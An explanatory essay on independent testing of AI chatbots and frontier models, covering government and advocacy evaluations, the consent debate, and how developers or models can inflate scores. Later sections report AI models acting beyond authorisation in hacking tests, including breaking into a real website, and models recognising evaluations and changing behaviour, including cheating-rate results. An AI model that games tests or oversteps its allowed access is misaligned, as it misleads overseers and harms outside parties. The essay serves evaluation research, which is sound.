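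Testing is harder for CAISI when a model's weights haven't been published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, that the two institutes tested before its weights were due to be released. The way the model was hosted meant they could run only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

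CAISI can test DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models without their agreement, but it answers to the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented its 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. CAISI has still published findings that suit the administration less. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found it more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

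### Chatbot tests by campaign and consumer groups

Campaign and consumer groups usually test the finished product. In March 2026, CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which X Corp. had sued over an earlier report, published a test of ten chatbots in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

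IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange. The test produced more than 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot if the researchers spread them evenly. If a chatbot helped in half of 70 exchanges, its true rate could plausibly be between 38 and 62 percent. A test of this size is large enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but not to reliably rank two chatbots in the middle.

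For Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), testers used Grok's mobile app, its website and its account on the social network X. Common Sense Media rated Grok "Unacceptable", citing weak safeguards, frequent sexual and violent material, and a failure to identify users under 18. It also criticized the developer's "dismissive response to safety concerns".

After Common Sense Media assessed Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025, Google admitted that some of Gemini's responses weren't working as intended and added safeguards. It also suggested that the report had covered features that users under 18 can't reach, but said it couldn't be sure without the test questions. Common Sense Media could have settled that point by sending Google the transcripts and account settings before publication, without giving Google any say over the rating.

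### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, rates companies' safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how it protects whistleblowers. Most came from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also emailed nine companies a 35-question survey on April 20, about six weeks before grading began.

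Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each expert covering the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

Five companies answered the survey. The institute graded all nine.

| Company | Answered the survey | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
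| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

The survey can reveal facts that testers couldn't learn by prompting a model. In an earlier round in 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released its model without first commissioning independent tests for dangerous capabilities. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company that doesn't disclose its good practices may also get the same grade as one that has none.

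Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights, because their customers add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This objection has some merit for indicators based on a developer's own safeguards. However, Alibaba Cloud also releases weights, and it got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

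Other companies have responded less directly. After the previous edition came out in December 2025, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety work as its models advanced. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in an apparently automated message, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its graders share those concerns. A different panel might have given more weight to everyday harms and less to plans for controlling future systems. xAI received a failing grade even though its founder, Elon Musk, was an early supporter of the institute.

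### The case against requiring consent

People who buy a product are normally free to say what they think of it, and few readers would trust a reviewer who needed the manufacturer's permission. Some consumer organizations buy products anonymously so that the manufacturer can't supply a better one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody relies on carmakers' own assessments of their cars' safety.

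Large buyers have even more reason to test. A school that gives a chatbot to hundreds of pupils is responsible for the consequences. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

The buyer's argument covers only products that people can buy, so it does not establish a right to access unreleased models or private weights.

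A right to refuse would also bias the published record. Suppose ten chatbots fail on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent of a group's prompts, so that the average failure rate is 5.5 percent. If every developer whose chatbot fails on more than 6 percent refuses to appear, four chatbots drop out. The other six average 3.5 percent. Every published score would be correct, but readers would think chatbots fail about a third less often than they do. They would also think the worst one fails on 6 percent of prompts, when the true figure is 10.

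Refusals could hide a decline as well. If all ten chatbots got worse by one percentage point the next year, the true average would rise to 6.5 percent. Only five would still be at or below 6 percent, and their average would be 4 percent, so the published average would rise by just half a point.

The size of the bias depends on what developers know when they decide whether to refuse. A developer that can veto a finished report has already seen its score. One that decides before the test has to guess, although a company that runs its own safety tests can probably guess well. If companies refused for reasons unrelated to their scores, the table would include fewer companies, but the average would be about right.

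The group could publish a list of the companies that refused. In theory, this would solve most of the problem, for reasons the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981. Readers who understood the pattern would expect the four missing chatbots to fail on 8.5 percent of prompts on average. The developer at 7 percent would then look better if it consented. The remaining three would then average 9 percent, so the developer at 8 percent would want to consent too. This would continue until only the worst developer was left, with nothing to gain by consenting.

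The Safety Index names companies that ignore its survey, but four of the nine still ignored it, which suggests that the prospect of being named doesn't make every company respond. Many customers never see such a list, and others may not treat silence as a bad sign. A company might reasonably conclude that not responding would harm it less than a failing grade.

The index also provides a rough real-world version of the refusal example. The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 points, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. If the institute had graded only the companies that answered, the overall average would have been 1.83 instead of 1.27. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from not answering, because survey participation is one of the 37 indicators and the graders had less evidence on companies that didn't take part. Even so, all four of those companies scored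 lower than any of the five that answered.

Uninvited testing can bias the record in a different way, because the evaluator picks the targets. CAISI's instructions single out Chinese models, and a campaign group may choose prompts that will make headlines. Requiring consent wouldn't prevent this, since developers would agree to flattering tests. Testing every major product helps more, as does setting the questions in advance, which CAISI did with its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

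### The case for consent

Developers want evaluators to ask first for three main reasons: developers know how their products are supposed to run, they have secrets to protect, and a test can affect people who aren't involved in it.

A tester who uses the wrong version or settings may publish a false rating, which is unfair to the company and misleads parents. Google complained of this kind of error in the Gemini assessment, and the mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2 shows that it can have a large effect. The tester needs information to avoid this mistake, but can get it without giving the developer a right to refuse the test. If the developer doesn't answer, the tester can follow the developer's published instructions, try to reproduce one of its published scores, and tell readers the settings used.

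Developers can also catch errors in a draft, which is a good reason to show them their results before publication. The full report of the Safety Index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in the table and C+ in the text, a slip that OpenAI would probably have noticed at once. Developers don't need the power to suppress results in order to correct them.

A tester with an ordinary account sees only what the developer shows its customers, so most tests done without the developer's agreement put few of its secrets at risk. A jailbreak might still expose a chatbot's hidden instructions or produce dangerous information. The tester can leave those details out of the public report and send them to the developer privately.

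Requiring the developer's consent is justified when a tester wants something that isn't public, such as private weights, an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. The developer can fairly set conditions on what the tester does with it. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute. It said that evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish without its approval, while results from testing before release were confidential or needed approval. Its current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is much harder to justify on grounds of secrecy, because it also covers the released product.

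**People outside the test.** OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that, during hacking tests run by two outside partners that summer, its models had reached the public internet and done things there that the testers had not authorized. One partner, UK AISI, had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not explicitly told them how they could use that access. In two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. UK AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

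In a test by Irregular, a security company, the models were not supposed to have internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website. One model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

OpenAI had agreed to both tests, but its agreement did not protect the owner of the website. In UK AISI's test, OpenAI's cooperation added to the danger, because the institute ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block hacking. Someone testing the public product without OpenAI's agreement would have had those filters in place. A sealed test environment, invented names that match no real address, close monitoring, and a rule for when to stop could have protected the owner. The same precautions are necessary when someone downloads a model with public weights and tests its hacking skills without telling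 the developer.

Tests of conversation also carry risks for outsiders, though smaller ones. If a tester pretends to be planning an attack and the developer reports the account to the police, officers may waste time on an invented threat. The tester could reduce this risk by writing prompts that name no real person or place, and by keeping records that would let the tester quickly explain the test. Registering the accounts with the developer would reduce it further, but would also give the developer advance notice.

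The group planning the self-harm rating therefore has good reasons to check its settings with the five developers, show them their results and keep real people out of its prompts. None of these reasons requires it to drop a chatbot from the table because its developer objects.

### What governments can require

Governments can legally require developers to allow testing instead of asking for their consent. The EU has done this for general-purpose models, while the US Congress is still considering bills and the White House relies on voluntary promises.

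| Measure | What it provides for | If the developer refuses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Evaluation by the EU's AI Office or experts appointed for it | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | No approval to release the model | Proposed |
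| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government could block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations set up by a new regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models | Proposed |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No legal penalty under the accord | Signed by companies |

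Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the Office has requested aren't enough to tell. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can demand access to the model through an API or by other technical means, and it can ask for the source code.

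The developer can't lawfully refuse, but it gets notice. The Commission's request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline for access, and mention the possible fine. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer will therefore know that a test is coming and broadly why, but Article 92 does not entitle it to see the test questions.

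These evaluations may not help parents choose a chatbot, because Article 92 concerns the underlying models and doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its results. The Act's confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets. A public rating could still give the AI Office a reason to look more closely at a developer.

The AI Office is also deciding which outside evaluators it will trust. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office discussed a proposed scoring system with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission published a report on the discussion in October and said its views might still change.

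In the United States, the government can already stop a release in some circumstances. The Future of Life Institute says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Such an order can take a model off the market, but it doesn't give evaluators access to the model or the public a report on it.

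The three main bills would create more regular powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in December and found that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on consent, because a developer would need the government's approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but it has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Under any of the three, a charity testing a chatbot would still depend on its own user accounts.

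The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These six companies include the makers of all five chatbots in the self-harm rating. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

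The deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, but a company that misses one breaks no law. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which creates the conflict of interest that distorted pollution readings in Gujarat. Making audits compulsory wouldn't be enough to make them useful. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

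## How advance notice can change an AI system's score

A developer that learns of a coming test, whether from a regulator or from an evaluator who works by agreement, can use that knowledge to make its product safer for everyone or to get a better score while most users notice no difference. Readers who see only the score can't tell which happened.

### Four routes from notice to a better score

Suppose the group behind the self-harm rating tells the five developers in March that it will test their chatbots in June. One developer retrains its model to detect distress and refer people to help in every kind of conversation. Its score improves because its product has improved. A parent who reads the rating in July learns how the chatbot behaves then, but not how careful the company is when it doesn't expect a test.

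Another developer might strengthen only its answers about self-harm. Northeastern's researchers found that companies had already done roughly this. The score would then be accurate for self-harm, provided the fix also works when real users raise the subject in their own words. But the same score would mislead a parent who took it as a sign that the chatbot handles eating disorders equally well. Training on leaked test questions is an extreme form of this narrow improvement, because the gains may not extend beyond those questions.

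A developer might instead identify the group's accounts and give them a stricter filter than the public gets, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. The score would then apply to a product that nobody else can use. Testers can also get a different version from the public by accident when a company releases a feature gradually, as OpenAI did with its teen mode.

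A developer might offer ten unreleased versions of its chatbot for testing and let the testers publish only the best score. The top-scoring version may really be better than the others, but part of its lead will be luck.

| Route | What ordinary users get | Does the score mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| General safety improvement | The same improvement | No, as long as the developer keeps the improvement |
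| Fix limited to the tested subject | An improvement on that subject only | Yes, if readers take it as a measure of safety in general |
| Different system for the tester | No improvement | Yes |
| Best of several versions | The winning version, if the developer releases it | Partly, because luck inflates the score |

The ways a developer can change its score require different amounts of notice. A developer that knows only the month of the test can make general improvements, but it needs to know the subject to make a narrow fix. It can serve the tester a different system only if it recognizes the tester's accounts or prompts. Reporting only the best of several versions requires the evaluator's cooperation, because the evaluator has to test them all and agree to leave the others out of the results.

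Contact with the developer can also change a score by correcting a poor setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that results for agents depend heavily on the harness, meaning the tools, memory and instructions that surround a model. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities has little reason to distrust that guidance, because it makes the model look more dangerous. In a comparison between companies, though, it could unfairly favor whichever company sends the best advice. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the exact system, harness and budget, and that they label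 comparisons in which each system had its own setup.

### How recognized prompts lower a failure rate

A developer may be able to recognize a test by its prompts, without identifying the tester's accounts. A filter could look for the wording or format of a known test and send any match to a more cautious model.

Let p be the chatbot's ordinary failure rate, q its failure rate on prompts that get special treatment, and d the share of test prompts that the developer recognizes. If the recognized prompts are about as difficult as the others, the measured failure rate is

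(1 − d)p + dq.

With p = 8 percent, q = 1 percent and d = 0.5, the measured rate is 4.5 percent. On the group's 1,000 prompts, the chatbot would fail about 45 times instead of 80. A competitor with a true failure rate of 6 percent would rank below it. The developer would need to recognize only about 29 percent of the prompts to rank above that competitor.

A larger test reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to the developer recognizing prompts. If the developer recognizes half of 100,000 prompts, the result will still be 4.5 percent, and the narrower margin of error will make it look more trustworthy.

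The same formula distinguishes a real fix from a misleading one. Some of real users' prompts about self-harm may also trigger the special treatment. Call that share u. If users' prompts are as difficult as the test's, users experience a failure rate of (1 − u)p + uq, and the test understates it by (d − u)(p − q). If the treatment covers half of the test prompts but only a tenth of users' prompts, users experience a failure rate of 7.3 percent, while the published figure is 4.5 percent. If it covers half of both, both rates are 4.5 percent and the score is accurate.

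An evaluator can estimate d only indirectly, for example by rewriting the prompts in a different style and checking whether the failure rate rises. A rise wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated, because disguised prompts can also be harder for a chatbot whose developer hasn't cheated. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate got many more harmful responses from ChatGPT by disguising its prompts.

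### The gain from choosing the best version

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a chatbot that are equally good. Their scores on a particular run will still differ by chance. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of the ten will score on average about 1.54s above the true level. The gain rises slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.56s for two to 1.87s for 20 and 2.25s for 50.

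If ten versions of a chatbot each fail on 5 percent of prompts, and each answers a fresh random sample of 1,000, the standard deviation of the measured failure rate, s, is about 0.7 percentage points. The best of the ten would show a failure rate of about 3.9 percent. If the group tested that version again with new prompts, its measured failure rate would average 5 percent, because it was no better than the others.

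Real versions usually differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly real. How much of it is real depends on how much of the variation between scores comes from quality rather than chance. If quality and chance contribute equally, about half of the expected lead remains when the versions are retested.

Luck inflates the published score only when the developer chooses the best version using the same results that the evaluator publishes. If a developer compares ten versions internally and releases the best one, luck in that comparison doesn't raise its score on an outside test with different questions. There is therefore little risk of this kind of inflation in the self-harm group's results if the group tests only the product on sale and publishes whatever it finds.

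### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, let developers do what the group should avoid. The site ranks models by how much people like their answers, not by how safe they are. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 percent.

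Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 to find models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided against.

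Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and sent their recommendations to the site before publication.

To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues simulated families of versions with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score in each family. One passage of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Those figures can't rest on the same assumptions, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain.

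The researchers also ran two experiments on the real site. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

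LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, arguing that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. By LMArena's calculation, a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this advantage shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive after the developer has chosen a version. The response also points out that the scores of the two identical copies fall within each other's margins of error.

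The two sides disagree about s, the standard deviation in the formula for the best of several versions. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27, and LMArena's 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. The identical copies are the most useful evidence because any difference between their scores is due to chance. Their margins of error were roughly ±20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. With that many votes, the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 16 points. This is much closer to LMArena's estimate than to the simulated 100 points, but it is enough to change a model's rank when several others have similar scores.

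The two versions of the larger model differed by 38 points, and their margins of error barely overlapped, so voters probably preferred one to the other. LMArena thinks it is good that its site helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning version.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replies that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even under open rules, companies that build more versions can enter more of them.

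Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena instead plans to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have arrived after release, but only if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. New votes correct better for luck, because they measure the winning version again after it has been chosen. However, the threshold seems too high, since a developer that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label. Publishing every score would also let readers see how many versions a developer tested to get a high rank.

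Data from the leaderboard may also help developers make narrow improvements. Developers that serve their own models can collect the prompts visitors send to them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of a model's training data that came from the site from zero to 70 percent, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena objects that the result can't show what would happen on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard contains only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of people. The experiment does show that training on one kind of question can raise a model's score without making it much better in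 general.

### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. The score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download was different, and Chatbot Arena later ranked it 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have expected to get the second-ranked model.

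The episode combined two of the routes. Meta had tested many private versions, and the version with the published score differed from the one it released. More votes would have measured the experimental version more precisely without revealing that difference. Singh and colleagues warn that the site did not guarantee that a listed version matched the public one. After release, an evaluator can avoid this mismatch by downloading the model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models, or by opening an ordinary account, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT.

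### Audits that a company can anticipate

Computer scientists have studied this problem mathematically, mostly for audits that check whether an automated system treats groups of people differently. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang consider a company that answers an auditor's questions and then replaces its model with another that gives the same answers to those questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate is still nearly correct for every such replacement.

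When a model is simple, an auditor can use a few questions to limit how much the company can later change it without contradicting its answers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a certain level. An auditor can ask about an income in the middle of the range, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cutoff, and so on. Ten questions narrow the cutoff to about a thousandth of the original range. If the lender later changes its rule but still gives the same ten answers, the new cutoff must be almost the same as the old one. Yan and Zhang developed methods for choosing such questions efficiently when the auditor knows the general type of model the company uses.

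In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that if a company's model can fit any data, no method of selecting audit questions works better than choosing them at random. This is because such a model's answers to some questions don't limit how it can answer others. They also tested popular types of models and found that those with more capacity to fit arbitrary data were harder to audit robustly.

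Large language models are extremely flexible, so the result suggests that a chatbot could answer the group's 1,000 prompts perfectly and handle the next one badly. The group can still estimate the failure rate from a random sample of realistic prompts, but only if the developer treats those prompts like any other user's. It is therefore more important to keep the developer from recognizing the prompts than to choose them cleverly.

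An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can sometimes catch a company that manipulates its responses. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyze a case in which a company gives the auditor fairer decisions than its customers receive. Changing decisions to look fair makes some of them wrong, and an auditor with reliable data can notice when there are too many errors. They show that the auditor's data must be private, because a company that knows the data can adjust its answers to pass both the fairness and accuracy checks. In experiments on two standard datasets, they measured how much unfairness a company could hide before the auditor would detect it.

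The self-harm group could use this idea by checking how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. If a developer made its chatbot unusually cautious toward the testers, the chatbot might refuse these too. Many such refusals would be a warning sign, though some chatbots are overcautious with everyone. None of the three papers tested chatbots or safety ratings, so they are more useful for understanding how an audit can fail than for estimating how often developers cheat.

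### Checking which system answered

An evaluator who suspects special treatment can compare the answers given to test accounts with those given to ordinary users. Chatbots vary their wording from one attempt to the next, so a single difference means little. The evaluator has to collect many answers from each source and use a statistical test to decide whether they could have come from the same system.

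Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether companies that host open-weight models serve the models they advertise. A host can save money by storing a model's weights with less precision. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected a changed model 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The differences don't show bad faith, because a host may change a model for ordinary engineering reasons.

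Those services could be compared with public weights, but the weights for ChatGPT and Claude aren't public. The self-harm group would need accounts that the developer can't connect with the test, such as volunteers' accounts. It would also have to match settings, region and date, because companies often release features gradually or test different versions on different users. A mismatch in any of these could look like special treatment.

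A determined company could evade the comparison. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues tested ways of detecting substituted models against providers that try to avoid detection. These providers might send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognize benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine one. They found that methods relying on text alone had serious limits against subtle or adaptive substitution. Checking the probabilities the model assigns to each word worked better, but many services don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which program is running, but using it would require the company's cooperation.

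This research aimed to catch hosts that give customers a worse model, but the same statistical comparison applies when an evaluator worries about getting a better model than customers get. For a public rating, a few undisclosed accounts are probably the most practical check, and a developer who knows they exist may be less likely to treat the known accounts differently.

### When the model itself recognizes a test

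A model may recognize a test from an artificial scenario or an oddly worded prompt, even if nobody at the company knows about the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, so an evaluator can face this problem even when it needs nothing from the developer.

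The newest government figures come from UK AISI's pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2, 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

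UK AISI's 96 percent figure covers all runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, including any in which its behavior didn't change. If its behavior had changed in all of them, then under the formula for recognized prompts and the same illustrative rates of 8 and 1 percent, the test would report a failure rate of about 1.3 percent instead of 8 percent. The figure doesn't show that this happened.

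In Anthropic's own audits, researchers used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. They found this in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model would be more or less safe in ordinary use.

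Experiments have produced mixed results on the size and direction of the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated did not change their performance significantly. Also telling them what the test measured changed it substantially, and a false description shifted it in the opposite direction from a true one.

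*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author called the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that models respond more to the purpose of a test than to the fact of being tested.

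Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's score. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 tasks in a setting where high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But Apollo Research found signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of samples, compared with none in otherwise similar samples without that incentive. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been overconfident in the result.

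Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Getting that access requires the developer's cooperation, whereas testing without warning makes it harder for the company to prepare. A developer could allow both by granting deep access to one group and leaving another free to test the public product unannounced.

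More realistic tests can make models less likely to identify them as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes tests that simulate a model's ordinary use. Models classified these simulations as tests about as often as they classified real use as a test, whereas traditional tests produced different rates. An outside group can also make its tests more realistic by imitating how people write, with typing errors, irrelevant details and conversations that reach the subject of self-harm gradually. Transluce's simulated users serve a similar purpose.

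### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared AI developers randomly chosen to receive advance notice of a test with developers who received none. The leaderboard experiments measured the gain from entering several versions, and the OpenAI and Fable 5.2 experiments gave notice to models rather than companies. The size of advance notice's effect on developers is therefore unknown, as is the share of any effect that reaches ordinary users.

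With only five developers, a simple trial would be almost useless. If the group gave advance notice to two of them at random, there would be ten possible pairs. Even if the notified pair improved more than all the others, that result would arise by chance one time in ten. The developers also differ greatly in size and resources, and a company that received notice might mention it to another.

The group could learn more by randomizing subjects instead of companies. It might divide its 1,000 prompts into 40 subjects, test every chatbot without warning, and then tell each developer about a different random half of the subjects. A second test three months later would show whether the announced subjects had improved more than the others. If they had, that would suggest fixes limited to those subjects, and testing from undisclosed accounts at the same time would show whether ordinary users also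 received the fixes. If both sets improved equally, the cause might be a general response to the notice or the developers' normal progress. Telling these apart would require a comparison with developers that had received no notice, which is difficult with only five developers.

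## Announced and unannounced inspection in other industries

Researchers in Denmark have run a randomized trial of advance notice with hospitals, but nobody has run one with AI developers. Inspectors and product testers in other industries have also had to decide how much warning to give. In one case, regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognize a test.

### American hospitals in inspection weeks

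Private bodies accredit most American hospitals. The best known, the Joint Commission, inspects its hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used records from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, to compare 244,787 admissions in weeks with unannounced inspections with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. The records covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points (0.03 to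 0.74).

A gap of 0.12 points comes to about 290 fewer deaths among all the patients admitted in inspection weeks, with an interval of about 25 to 540, and is too small to notice at any single hospital. To check whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes from the shuffled dates.

*Under Scrutiny*, an article by Miller from Harvard Medical School, reports that the improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. Hospital infections and most other things inspectors look for did not change. The researchers suspect that staff were more careful while someone was watching.

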